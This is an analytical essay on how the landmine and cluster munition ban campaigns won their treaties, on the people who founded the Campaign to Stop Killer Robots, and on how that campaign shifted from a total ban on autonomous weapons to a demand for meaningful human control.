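# From the landmine and cluster munition campaigns to Stop Killer Robots

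## How the landmine and cluster munition campaigns won their treaties

Humanitarian disarmament is an approach to arms control that seeks treaties on particular weapons to prevent human suffering, rather than to balance military power between states. It took shape in the 1990s, when a coalition of non-governmental organisations and a group of mostly small and medium-sized governments won the 1997 treaty that bans antipersonnel landmines. A second coalition, which included many of the same organisations, helped win a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. Some of those campaigners then turned to autonomous weapons systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. In October 2012 they formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now Stop Killer Robots), which they launched in London in April 2013. It also seeks a treaty, but governments have discussed the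 subject for more than a decade without starting to negotiate one, and a conference in Geneva in November 2026 ended without a mandate to do so.

Stop Killer Robots inherited a method from the landmine and cluster munition campaigns. Judging how well that method suits autonomous weapons requires knowing what it consisted of and which parts of it secured the two earlier treaties.

### The weapons, the convention and the method

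An antipersonnel mine is a small explosive charge that lies on or just under the ground and goes off when a person steps on it or catches a tripwire. It can stay live for decades, so the person who sets it off may be a soldier or, long after the fighting, a farmer or a child. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. One French artillery shell spread 63 of them across 10,000 to 18,000 square metres, according to *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), a history of the cluster munition treaty. Some submunitions fail to explode and remain dangerous, much as mines do. In Laos, the worst case, around 270 million submunitions fell between 1964 and 1973, and an estimated 80 million did not go off, according to Xinhua's *Laos calls for shared humanitarian responsibility to heal wounds of war*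 (2026).

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants whatever weapon they use. Rules about a particular weapon need their own treaty, and from 1980 states usually negotiated them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations framework treaty that restricts weapons through separate protocols rather than in its main text. The member states meet every year in Geneva and, about every five years, hold a Review Conference that decides what the convention will work on next. They decide by consensus, so any one state can block a proposal.

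A reasonable argument for the consensus rule is that a restriction achieves little unless the armies that use the weapon accept it. The problem is that the rule also lets those armies decide how strict the restriction will be. CCW states did ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, but no army had come to depend on them.

The campaigners' method had five parts. They built a coalition broad enough to lobby in many capitals at once, documented harm to civilians, and reduced their case to one simple demand. They also found a small core group of governments willing to lead the diplomacy with them. When the CCW failed to deliver, the core group moved the negotiation to a forum where no state had a veto. *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics* (Krause, 2014) gives an overlapping list of what such campaigns need: resources, strategic partnerships, an issue that people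 can come to see differently, and a high level of uncertainty about policy. Whether that uncertainty exists is largely a matter of luck, however well a campaign does everything else.

### Landmines, 1992 to 1997

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992: Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, medico international, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Most had encountered the problem in the field while fitting artificial limbs, clearing mines or recording abuses. The coalition grew to more than a thousand organisations, each of which could press its own government in its own language. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which normally works by quiet diplomacy, also ran its own public campaign.

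Most governments then regarded the mine as an ordinary defensive weapon, lawful if soldiers laid it with care. Campaigners had to change that view before anyone would discuss a ban. They began with reports from field hospitals and from countries such as Cambodia, which showed for the first time how many people mines were maiming and in how many places. They used photographs and survivors' testimony to show who some of the victims were, and counted what mines cost a country in lost farmland, clearance and lifelong medical care. In 1998 the political scientist Richard Price described how campaigners had also linked mines to the existing taboo on chemical and other weapons of mass destruction, by arguing that mines too kill indiscriminately and on a large scale. He called this grafting. The remaining objection was that mines were militarily useful, which campaigners answered with studies that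 found they had little military value. Critics noted that the campaign presented civilians as the most likely victims despite some data that pointed the other way.

The ICBL demanded a total ban and pursued it first through the CCW. France had requested a Review Conference, which met in several sessions in 1995 and 1996. Campaigners lobbied delegates and published lists of governments that supported and opposed a ban. In May 1996 the conference produced an amended protocol that left mines legal. It required mines to be detectable and those outside marked and guarded areas to self-destruct after a set time. In effect, it separated "smart" mines from "dumb" ones, which suited the armies that could afford smart mines.

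Because the protocol was weak, the governments that wanted more decided to act without the rest. Canada invited them to Ottawa in October 1996, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by asking them to return by December 1997 to sign a treaty that did not yet exist. They signed it that December. The negotiations, known as the Ottawa process, ran through a series of conferences in different capitals and differed from the CCW in two rules. A two-thirds majority could settle any point on which consensus failed, and only states that accepted the goal of a ban could vote. To take a full part in the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, a government had to endorse a declaration drawn up in Brussels that June. Other governments could attend only as observers.

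The second rule seems to me-too governments a formality, but it decided who could weaken the text.

In Oslo, the United States asked for, among other things, an exception for the Korean peninsula. That request could have held up the treaty in Geneva, but in Oslo the American delegation had to persuade the other countries. It failed to do so and left without agreeing to the text. China, India and Russia had stayed away.

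Jody Williams coordinated the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) and shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with it. *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace* puts the number of signatures on the landmine treaty at 121. She concluded that "small and middle powers can work together with civil society". *Banning Landmines* (2008), the practitioners' own history, which she edited with Stephen Goose and Mary Wareham, has "citizen diplomacy" in its subtitle. Independent scholars broadly agree about the partnership but give more weight to the timing, because the Cold War had just ended and governments had begun to talk about the security of people as well as of borders.

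### Cluster munitions, 2003 to 2008

Campaigners founded the Cluster Munition Coalition (CMC) in The Hague in November 2003. Much of the organization it needed already existed. *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen 2019) argues that coalitions are hard to build but easy to maintain, because trust and routines outlast the campaign that created them, and that new coalitions therefore tend to resemble old ones.

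Campaigners did not at first demand a ban on cluster munitions, as they had with landmines. In 1999, after NATO had dropped cluster bombs on Yugoslavia, Human Rights Watch called for a moratorium. The Cluster Munition Coalition's founding appeal likewise asked governments to stop using, making and trading the weapon until they had solved its humanitarian problems. A moratorium leaves open the possibility that engineers can fix the weapon, and much of the later negotiation was about whether they had.

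Israel's heavy use of cluster munitions in southern Lebanon in July and August 2006 brought the campaign new evidence and attention. That November, around 30 countries pressed the CCW's Review Conference to act, but it agreed only to further expert talks. Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, then announced a separate conference in Oslo, where 46 of the 49 governments present agreed in February 2007 to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Borrie (2008), in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*, lists the core group as Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru.

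The Oslo process grew quickly, and its membership changed. Sixty-eight states came to Lima in May 2007 and 138 registered for Vienna in December, many of them developing countries that cared more about the weapon's effects than its uses. A separate meeting in Belgrade brought together 22 countries with cluster munitions on their own soil. A loose group of American allies that called themselves "like-minded", including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, instead wanted to keep some of their cluster munitions and to go on fighting alongside the United States.

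The United States stayed out of the Oslo process. Its officials argued that no treaty could solve the problem without the major producers and users, and in 2007 they began to support negotiations in the CCW. Borrie thinks that without pressure from the Oslo process, the CCW would probably not have adopted even its limited mandate that November, to "negotiate a proposal". The two forums can be compared fairly because both were working on the same weapon in the same months. In January 2008 the CCW's experts had a one-page draft definition of a cluster munition with 40 sets of square brackets, each marking a disagreement, and more than 50 possible readings.

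In the Oslo process, the core group's control of the draft probably mattered as much as the rule allowing a two-thirds vote. The group's members revised a single text after each meeting, using their own judgment of where opinion lay. At Wellington in February 2008, the chair, Don MacKay of New Zealand, refused to let the like-minded states rewrite the text, and their proposals went into a separate compendium instead. The rules for the final conference, in Dublin that May, again allowed a two-thirds vote. No vote took place, but everyone knew that one could, and the conference president, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh of Ireland, told delegates on the first day that they would adopt a convention by the end of the following week.

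### Settling what counted as a cluster munition

The Oslo Declaration had promised to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", so each government could believe that its own did not. The core group dropped the phrase from its text for Vienna, which defined cluster munitions broadly, banned everything within the definition and left three blank spaces for exclusions. A government that wanted to keep a particular weapon now had to explain why that weapon should be excluded.

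France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Britain proposed to exempt accurate and reliable cluster munitions, and cited the ICRC in support. The ICRC objected that it had described inaccuracy and unreliability as faults of nearly all existing cluster munitions, not as criteria for exemptions. The hardest case was the M85, a submunition with a self-destruct device that several of the like-minded states owned. Researchers from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and Norwegian People's Aid, with the bomb disposal expert Colin King, compared Norwegian test data with what surveyors had found in Lebanon, and concluded that the device did not make the M85 safe enough to keep. By Borrie's account, their presentation in Vienna made a strong impression and ended the argument that a better fuse would solve the problem.

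MacKay then spent the first week in Dublin going through the remaining proposals one at a time. He did it in open sessions, with the ICRC and campaigners in the room, and asked of each feature what it would do for civilians. Most of the proposals turned out to describe whatever the proposing government had in its stores. The exclusion that survived has five conditions, and a weapon must meet all of them:

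- it contains fewer than ten submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target;
- each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism;
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it if that mechanism fails.

The treaty banned the M85 but allowed the German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS, artillery shells whose submunitions search for individual vehicles. A large bloc of mainly developing countries, which the core group nicknamed the "teetotallers", had wanted no exclusions from the ban. Some campaigners felt that their own negotiators had conceded too much, though the complaint soon faded.

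Britain was the other uncertainty, having fought to keep the M73, a helicopter rocket that the draft would ban. The CMC had good contacts in the British press and parliament, and on the opening day of the conference several retired generals called in *The Times* for Britain to give up its stocks. In the second week Prime Minister Gordon Brown rejected the defence case and accepted a ban on every cluster munition then in British service. In return, the like-minded states got Article 21, which lets a member's forces take part in joint operations with a non-member that uses the weapon. The CMC tried to tighten the article on the last afternoon but failed because Canada would accept no further change. On 30 May 2008, 107 states adopted the treaty.

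CCW members kept negotiating on cluster munitions until November 2011, when they rejected a draft protocol. This time supporters of the ban did much of the blocking, because the draft would have authorised weapons that the Dublin treaty prohibited. The consensus rule, which can obstruct a strong standard, can also protect one that has already been written elsewhere.

### What the treaties changed

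The Mine Ban Treaty requires its members to stop using, making and transferring antipersonnel mines at once, destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the ICBL's annual survey. The stockpile rule has worked best. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, reports that 94 member states have destroyed more than 55 million mines and that 32 members have finished clearance. Clearance is slow elsewhere, and at least 57 states and other areas still have mines in the ground, according to UN News (2025). MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) states that 163 square kilometres were cleared in 2025. Clearance under the cluster munition treaty is also behind. MAG (2026) cites an assessment that no member was on track to meet its clearance obligations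 by the September 2026 Review Conference.

The campaigners also expected the treaties to restrain states that never joined, by making the weapons shameful to use. For about two decades the record on mines supported them. Legal trade in antipersonnel mines all but stopped, the number of producing countries fell from more than fifty to about a dozen, and in most years only a handful of governments laid new ones. It is hard to say how much of this restraint came from stigma, since few of the armies concerned were fighting wars in which they would have wanted mines. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a much harder test. The United States, which was outside the mine treaty but had halted mine exports in 1992, began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and ended the export halt in November 2024, when it agreed to send mines there.

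Five states that border Russia have left the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. They cited the "security situation in our region", according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Lithuania had already left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025. A state can leave the Mine Ban Treaty on six months' notice, but not while it is at war, so Ukraine could not lawfully leave. In July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty instead, a step that Landmine Monitor calls unlawful.

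The treaty had 166 members in December 2025, when the five withdrawing states were still serving out their notice, and 162 in November 2026, after they had left and Lebanon had joined. The loss is small but serious, because these governments had accepted the humanitarian argument and given up the weapon, then decided they might need it against a threatening neighbour. The latest survey found new mine use by Russia, Myanmar, North Korea, Iran and Ukraine. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020 according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). About 84 per cent of them were civilians.

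For its May 2026 guide, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic interviewed fourteen campaigners, three of whom work for Stop Killer Robots, about what to do next. They would keep the humanitarian purpose, the partnerships and the commitment to international law, but change much of the rest, especially the argument. The guide concedes that humanitarian arguments alone may not persuade, and advises campaigners to argue also that a ban protects a state's own soldiers and civilians by keeping the weapon out of an enemy's arsenal. That argument is hard to make to Finland, because Russia never joined the mine treaty, and the guide does not really address this problem.

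The guide's advice about where to campaign is more convincing. Ministers and parliaments at home made the decisions to withdraw, not diplomats in Geneva. Alma Taslidžan of Humanity & Inclusion (formerly Handicap International) wants campaigners to "speak less in Geneva and more in Nairobi and Brussels and DC". The guide therefore favours national groups, which know their own country's fears, along with regional meetings and a wider public that includes faith leaders, technology workers and even the military. All of this is limited by money. Humanitarian funding worldwide fell by more than 30 per cent between 2024 and 2025, and the guide suggests that campaigns share staff and travel costs. It also suggests reminding particular governments of their past, and names Canada and Norway.

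## The people and organisations that founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

Most of the people who founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had worked on landmines, cluster munitions or both, some for around twenty years. They had worked for the same few organisations, and two were married to each other. A small group of scientists and philosophers joined them. This group had begun warning about armed robots before any disarmament organisation would take on the subject.

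### The campaigners

In January 2006 Jody Williams, the ICBL's founding coordinator, set up the Nobel Women's Initiative with five other women who had won the Nobel Peace Prize. The group uses its founders' standing to draw attention to women working for peace and equality. In an April 2011 article in the *International Journal of Intelligence Ethics*, Williams called for a ban on "fully autonomous attack and kill robotic weapons", according to *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the launch statement of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

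Steve Goose, her husband, was a congressional staffer and a researcher at the Center for Defense Information in Washington before he joined Human Rights Watch in 1993, according to the organisation's *Stephen Goose*. He worked on the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers and on both later treaties. He chaired the ICBL from 1997 to 2024 and ran Human Rights Watch's Arms Division from 2002 to 2024.

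Mary Wareham, a New Zealander, began her career as a researcher for her country's parliament. According to Human Rights Watch's *Mary Wareham*, she helped Williams coordinate the ICBL in 1996 and 1997, moved to Human Rights Watch in 1998 and set up the Landmine Monitor there. She worked at Oxfam New Zealand during the cluster munition negotiations and became advocacy director of Goose's division in 2012.

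Thomas Nash came from the same country and the same university, Victoria University of Wellington. He met ICBL members while working for New Zealand's disarmament ambassador in Geneva, moved to Ottawa in 2003 to work for Mines Action Canada, and took over as CMC coordinator a year later. He was 31 when he stepped down in January 2011, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Campaigners grateful to outgoing CMC coordinator* (2011).

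Richard Moyes ran bomb disposal projects for the Mines Advisory Group before becoming policy director of Landmine Action, a British charity. As co-chair of the CMC, he led its work on definitions, according to openDemocracy's *Richard Moyes*. By 2008 he was interested in a campaign against autonomous weapons but found little support for it in his own organisation. In 2011 he and Nash founded Article 36, named after the article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that calls for scrutiny of new weapons. Nash told UNA-UK, Britain's United Nations association, in 2014 that they "couldn't see any existing organisation where we would have the flexibility" to work on whatever weapon needed attention. Laura Boillot, who became director of the CMC after Nash left, soon joined them.

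### From New York to London

By 2012 the idea of a ban was circulating among these people. The Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi (now PAX) published a report on drones and robots in May 2011. An internal planning memo at Human Rights Watch mentioned autonomous weapons that October, and staff passed it around for about a year "with no particular urgency", Wareham later told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen. Article 36 publicly called for a ban in March 2012.

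Human Rights Watch then invited about a dozen activists to discuss what to do. They met in New York on 19 October 2012, and the seven organisations they represented agreed to form a campaign. (This account follows the campaign's own statement, which dates from only six months after the meeting. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen put the meeting in November and name a partly different seven.) In *Passing the Baton*, Wareham recalls starting with no allies, funds, staff or website.

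On 19 November Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which gave the campaign's prospective members, journalists and critics a text to consult. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer who had done field research on cluster munitions, wrote the 50-page report. Goose edited it and Williams commented on it extensively. *Losing Humanity* concluded that fully autonomous weapons would be unlikely to comply with international humanitarian law in most present-day fighting, and that nobody would clearly be responsible for what they did. No non-governmental organisation had examined the subject in such depth before.

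Two days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch (2013) described it as in effect "the world's first moratorium" on lethal fully autonomous weapons. That description was generous, since senior officials could waive the directive. Still, the campaigners could now point out that the Pentagon also thought autonomous weapons needed rules.

The campaign launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013, when a friendly-looking humanoid robot handed out bumper stickers in Parliament Square. The day before, 60 people from 33 organisations in ten countries had met to plan their work. The campaigners demanded a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. They were also looking ahead to the Human Rights Council session that opened on 27 May, where Christof Heyns, the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, was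 due to report on such weapons.

### An old structure and one newcomer

A steering committee of nine organisations led the campaign, and Wareham coordinated it while remaining an employee of Human Rights Watch. The ICBL had worked much the same way in the 1990s, when its small leadership was mostly people its member organisations could spare. The CMC began more loosely, with a name, a logo and a general plan. Nash gradually became its coordinator because Mines Action Canada had the money to pay him. The CMC had no dedicated staff until September 2006. Early in 2007, with a treaty process about to start, it appointed three co-chairs to speed up decisions.

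The new campaign differed most from the CMC in its terms of membership. Any non-governmental organisation, community group or professional association could join if it supported the call for a ban and was willing to act on it. CMC members had argued for years over whether to demand a ban. Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada were still resisting one in January 2007, and the coalition compromised by leaving each member free to campaign for a total prohibition. The founders of the new campaign settled its goal in New York ("We agreed on the goal of the campaign", Wareham told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen) and only then invited others to endorse it. This avoided a long internal quarrel, but organisations that wanted a different demand arrived too late to change it.

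Eight of the nine committee members had a link to the earlier campaigns. Human Rights Watch, Mines Action Canada, IKV Pax Christi and the Association for Aid and Relief, Japan had taken part as organisations, while Article 36 and the Nobel Women's Initiative brought people who had led those campaigns. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen also count the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom among those closely involved in the ICBL, along with the Pugwash Conferences, a scientists' organisation best known for its work on nuclear weapons. The only newcomer was the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC).

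Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield with no background in advocacy, began calling for an international code of conduct on autonomous weapons in 2007. In 2009 he founded ICRAC with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. They could speak about the machines with an authority the treaty campaigners lacked. At the campaign's launch, Sharkey explained that killer robots were not "self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots" but computer-directed weapons, which an enemy could hack, jam or fool. Altmann had studied how to verify disarmament agreements, which would matter if governments started to negotiate.

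The committee was short of members from poorer countries. Its four national organisations came from Britain, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands. By contrast, the CMC's 17-member board included Afghan landmine survivors and national campaigns from Cambodia, Colombia and Nepal, according to Truthout's *Cluster Munition Coalition*. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee members* (2018) shows that by October 2018 the committee had added Amnesty International and SEHLAC, a Latin American network.

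The Nobel Women's Initiative mainly offered access and attention. In May 2014, at the first United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons, Williams delivered a statement endorsed by more than 20 Nobel peace laureates, among them Desmond Tutu, Lech Wałęsa, F. W. de Klerk and the ICBL. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nobel laureates call for killer robots ban* (2014) reports that they warned such weapons would "completely and forever change the face of war" and backed the campaign's call for a ban. Governments had agreed the previous November to hold the meeting, so the statement cannot have produced it, but it did show them that the demand for a ban had respectable support well beyond the disarmament world.

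Williams also noticed that all 18 experts invited to address the meeting were men. She wrote in *Foreign Policy* that organisers had quietly told male campaigners that "there were no suitable women", although the campaign's own events on the same topics had included both men and women. Article 36 began collecting the names of men who would refuse to speak on all-male panels, and more than three dozen signed within days.

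### Why they took up this issue

Autonomous weapons were an odd issue to campaign on in 2012. They had no known victims, no government had offered to lead, and campaigns on nuclear weapons and on explosive weapons in populated areas already drew on the same people and donors. Scholars disagree about why experienced campaigners chose the issue anyway.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter gives the main role to gatekeeper organisations, well-connected groups whose decision to take up an issue leads others to follow. She identifies two in disarmament, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch. Both at first dismissed autonomous weapons as too close to science fiction. ICRC president Jakob Kellenberger discussed the weapons in a speech in September 2011, and Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* the following year. In her account, other organisations took the subject seriously only after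 that.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen instead explain new campaigns through what they call issue-professionals, people who carry their expertise and contacts from one organisation to the next. On this view, a new campaign starts when an old one winds down and frees its staff, whether or not political conditions are favourable. Organisations also compete to be among a coalition's founders, because the founders largely decide how everyone else will present the issue.

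To test this, they compared six campaigns: landmines, cluster munitions, small arms, nuclear weapons, explosive weapons and killer robots. They took the list of partners from each campaign's website, mapped the links between the partners' sites and calculated how central each one was. They then interviewed people at the most central organisations, asked them who else had mattered, and traced individual careers through LinkedIn, Facebook and campaign documents.

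The same organisations kept reappearing on steering committees, often with little experience of the weapon in question. The same people reappeared too. Boillot, for instance, worked on small arms, then cluster munitions, then explosive weapons. The pattern is particularly clear in the nuclear campaign, which began in 2007 with traditional anti-war arguments and turned to humanitarian ones around 2010, as work on cluster munitions was ending. Norwegian People's Aid, Pax Christi and Article 36 later joined its new committee.

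The campaigners' own words support this part of the argument. Boillot said that if you know a skilled campaigner, "you will reach out to them", and Wareham called the landmine campaign "the backbone" of everything her division had done since. By her account, Human Rights Watch first approached organisations it knew from its work on cluster munitions and only later contacted Sharkey, who had worked on autonomous weapons longer than any of them.

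The evidence for competition is much weaker. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen infer it largely from the order of events, since Human Rights Watch began serious work soon after Article 36 called for a ban. But the internal memo at Human Rights Watch was written five months before that call, and Williams had called for a ban a year before Article 36 did. The organisations said to be competing then founded the campaign together. The paper also suggests that Human Rights Watch had to move early to keep ICRAC's preference for regulation from prevailing, but by the launch ICRAC also supported a ban.

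Capacity freed by the earlier campaigns only partly explains the timing of the new one. The cluster munition treaty entered into force in August 2010, Nash left the CMC five months later, and the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Who we are* dates its merger with the ICBL to 2011. But Nash and Moyes had already helped start the explosive weapons network in March 2011. Boillot complained in 2017 that running three campaigns at once had "caused a scarcity of resources", and Wareham said funding was falling. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen call this a "pathology" of competition. They may be right, but a theory is hard to disprove if it has campaigns beginning both when resources become available and when they do not.

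The study also covers only campaigns that got started, six in all, so it cannot show how often a gatekeeper stops one, which is half of Carpenter's claim. Links between websites are a poor measure of commitment. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom ranked as the most central member of the killer robots campaign, but its disarmament website used the phrase "killer robots" 28 times and "nuclear ban negotiations" 228 times. The sourcing has slips as well. The paper dates an answer from Nash to a 2016 interview, but it matches word for word what he told UNA-UK two years earlier.

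Carpenter seems to be wrong about the ICRC and right about Human Rights Watch. Kellenberger said that autonomous systems had not yet been turned into weapons and asked his audience to consider that they might reduce civilian casualties, so this was hardly a call to campaign. Human Rights Watch seems to have been almost indispensable. Sharkey had been pressing the issue since 2007, Moyes had raised it in 2008 and Article 36 had published its call, but no coalition formed until Human Rights Watch convened one and lent it a coordinator. Most likely, a few people who knew each other well wanted the campaign, and it became possible once one of them could bring in a large organisation.

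It is harder to tell whether they acted out of conviction or professional interest, because both would lead someone with fifteen years' experience of weapons treaties towards another one. Wareham writes that "doing nothing was not an option" and that the founders trusted their "tried and tested methodology". She also says that officials, including serving officers, asked where the campaign had been, and that militaries were already arguing among themselves about replacing soldiers with machines. If she is right, the issue was riper for a campaign than Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen allow, but her account is less than neutral because it comes from the essay she wrote when she left as coordinator.

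### Changes of leadership

Wareham coordinated the campaign until March 2021, when she moved back to New Zealand but stayed with Human Rights Watch. By then the campaign had outgrown its 2012 arrangement. It had 174 member organisations and had distributed 82 grants across 62 countries in 2020, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020* (2022). Its own staff took over more of the public role, guided by Article 36, and Moyes coordinated the coalition until 2024.

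Human Rights Watch reorganised its arms work that year. Goose became arms campaigns director of the new Crisis, Conflict and Arms Division, according to Human Rights Watch, and Wareham became its deputy director. Moyes is still a director of Article 36, alongside Boillot, but Nash is no longer on its staff. Moyes also sits on the British defence ministry's advisory panel on the ethics of AI.

In January 2025 Nicole van Rooijen became executive director of what is now Stop Killer Robots, a registered association in Geneva. She had spent more than a decade at the ICRC, including postings in Afghanistan, Colombia and Gaza, and had not come from the landmine or cluster munition coalitions. The organisation's *About Us* page lists more than 300 member organisations and a steering committee of twelve. Human Rights Watch, Article 36, Mines Action Canada, PAX and ICRAC remain from the committee's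 original nine members, while the Nobel Women's Initiative, Pugwash, the Women's International League and the Japanese association are no longer on it. The newer members include Privacy International, a Buddhist organisation and a Nigerian youth group. Some staff still come from the old network, including Elizabeth Minor, formerly of Article 36, who became head of policy in August 2025.

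## Arguing for a ban without victims or a clearly defined weapon

The landmine campaigners had survivors who could speak, hospital records to count and a small object that anyone could recognise, but the founders of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had none of these in 2013.

Campaigners also had trouble defining which weapons they meant, because autonomy is a function, not a type of weapon. The political scientist Frank Sauer points out in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) that almost any weapon can have autonomous functions. Nobody can tell from the outside how much a weapon depends on its operator. A drone that picks its own target may look just like one flown by a pilot, and it causes the same wounds.

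The campaigners therefore argued from what they expected to happen. At its launch, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots gave four main reasons for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban". Two had appeared in *Losing Humanity*: machines would lack the judgement that the laws of war require, for example to tell soldiers from civilians, and nobody would clearly be to blame for an unlawful killing. The other two were that countries that had held back would feel forced to join an arms race, and that governments might go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. These fears were reasonable, but they were predictions, and a government that wanted the weapons could respond with different ones.

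### The ban on blinding lasers

The 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers gave the campaigners one good precedent for banning a weapon before armies widely used it. Armies had been interested in lasers since the 1960s, mostly for measuring distances and guiding munitions. But a beam that could destroy a tank's optical sensors could also blind its crew. Sweden and Switzerland took up the idea of a ban in 1986, and the ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. The ICRC argued that the injury was permanent, that no prosthesis could help, and that blindness was among the injuries people feared most.

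The United States at first opposed a ban on blinding lasers, then became one of its main supporters but insisted that it be narrow. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, but the United States and Britain succeeded in limiting the ban to lasers designed to blind permanently. This let armies keep their laser rangefinders, and they gave up very little.

The protocol shows that governments can ban a weapon by consensus without waiting for casualties. It also gave the new campaign a link to past success. The launch statement credits Human Rights Watch with leading the effort, although Sweden, Switzerland and the ICRC had worked on it for years before Human Rights Watch became involved.

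The precedent fits badly in other ways. Everyone already knew what blindness was, so the ICRC could describe the harm without pointing to any battlefield victims. Autonomous weapons kill with ordinary bullets and explosives, so campaigners have no distinctive injury to describe. Negotiators could also distinguish blinding lasers from useful ones by what they were designed to do. That test does not work for autonomous weapons, because armies want the same feature that campaigners object to, the ability to attack without waiting for a person.

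The laser case was also a warning that diplomats may set aside a weapon that has no victims yet. When they first discussed blinding lasers in the 1970s, they classed them as "future weapons" and turned to napalm, which was already burning people.

### Publicity in place of evidence

The name "killer robots" was meant to help campaigners argue for a ban without victims or a clearly defined weapon. It was short and alarming, and journalists liked it, but they tended to illustrate it with a picture of the Terminator, so Noel Sharkey spent part of the launch explaining what the campaign was not about. Governments that opposed a treaty could then call the whole discussion premature.

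The campaign relied for authority on people who could not be dismissed as cranks, such as the Nobel laureates who issued a statement in 2014. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation outside the campaign, published an open letter from researchers in AI and robotics. The letter, which Stephen Hawking endorsed, called autonomous weapons "the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms". A second letter, in August 2017, was addressed to the CCW. Tens of thousands of people signed one or more of these appeals. Although the researchers could not describe what the weapons had done, they were useful witnesses because they knew what engineers would soon be able to build.

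The institute was also behind *Slaughterbots*, a short film released in November 2017 and made with advice from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In it, swarms of palm-sized drones use facial recognition to find people and kill them with small explosive charges. The film reached a wide audience and gave the campaign an image of the weapon and its victims, though both were fictional. It probably did as much as any report to make people fear the weapons, but it also made the weapons look more like science fiction.

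Opinion polls helped campaigners claim that the public was on their side. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, cite Charli Carpenter's 2013 survey, in which 55 per cent of 1,000 Americans opposed autonomous weapons, and a 2018 YouGov poll in which 71 per cent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI. An Ipsos poll for the campaign in late 2018 found 61 per cent opposed across 26 countries. These polls are a weaker guide to what people would accept in wartime, because most respondents lived in countries that were not under attack and were judging a weapon they had never seen used.

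### From a total ban to human control

CCW governments began to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014 and spent the first two or three years struggling to define them. Sauer thinks some governments complained about the lack of a definition mainly to slow the talks, and that seeking one was a mistake from the start. Officials can define, count and destroy mines, but they cannot do that with autonomy, a function that engineers can add to almost anything.

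The alternative was to look at the steps of an attack, which are finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, selecting it and engaging it. Many weapons already perform some of the early steps by themselves. The ICRC calls selecting and engaging the "critical functions" and defines autonomous weapons by those two alone. The United States used much the same definition, and the campaign adopted it.

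From 2013, Article 36 argued that people must keep "meaningful human control" over attacks, a demand governments could accept without agreeing on what a killer robot was. Jody Williams had already called human control "essential" at the campaign's launch, but the idea now became central to the campaign. It spread quickly among governments, partly because they could endorse it in Geneva without giving up any weapon.

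In November 2019 the campaign published the elements of a treaty that would keep the ban and add a duty of control. Docherty, in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, explained the proposal three months later. It would apply to every weapon that selects and engages targets on the basis of data from sensors, and it has three parts:

- a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, in policing as well as in war;
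- bans on weapons that by their nature operate without such control, and on all weapons that select people as targets;
- duties on the use of everything else, for example to make sure that operators understand the weapon and to limit where and for how long it operates.

Docherty also spells out what meaningful control requires beyond switching the weapon on. The operator needs to understand the weapon and the surroundings, and needs time to think. The weapon has to behave predictably and allow a person to intervene. There should also be limits on what it targets and on where and for how long it operates.

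She prefers "control" to "human judgment" because a person can exercise judgment about an attack without being able to direct it. She replies to those who find "control" too abstract that international law already holds commanders responsible for forces under their "effective control". That is a fair answer, but courts have had many cases in which to define "effective control" and may never hear one about a drone's software.

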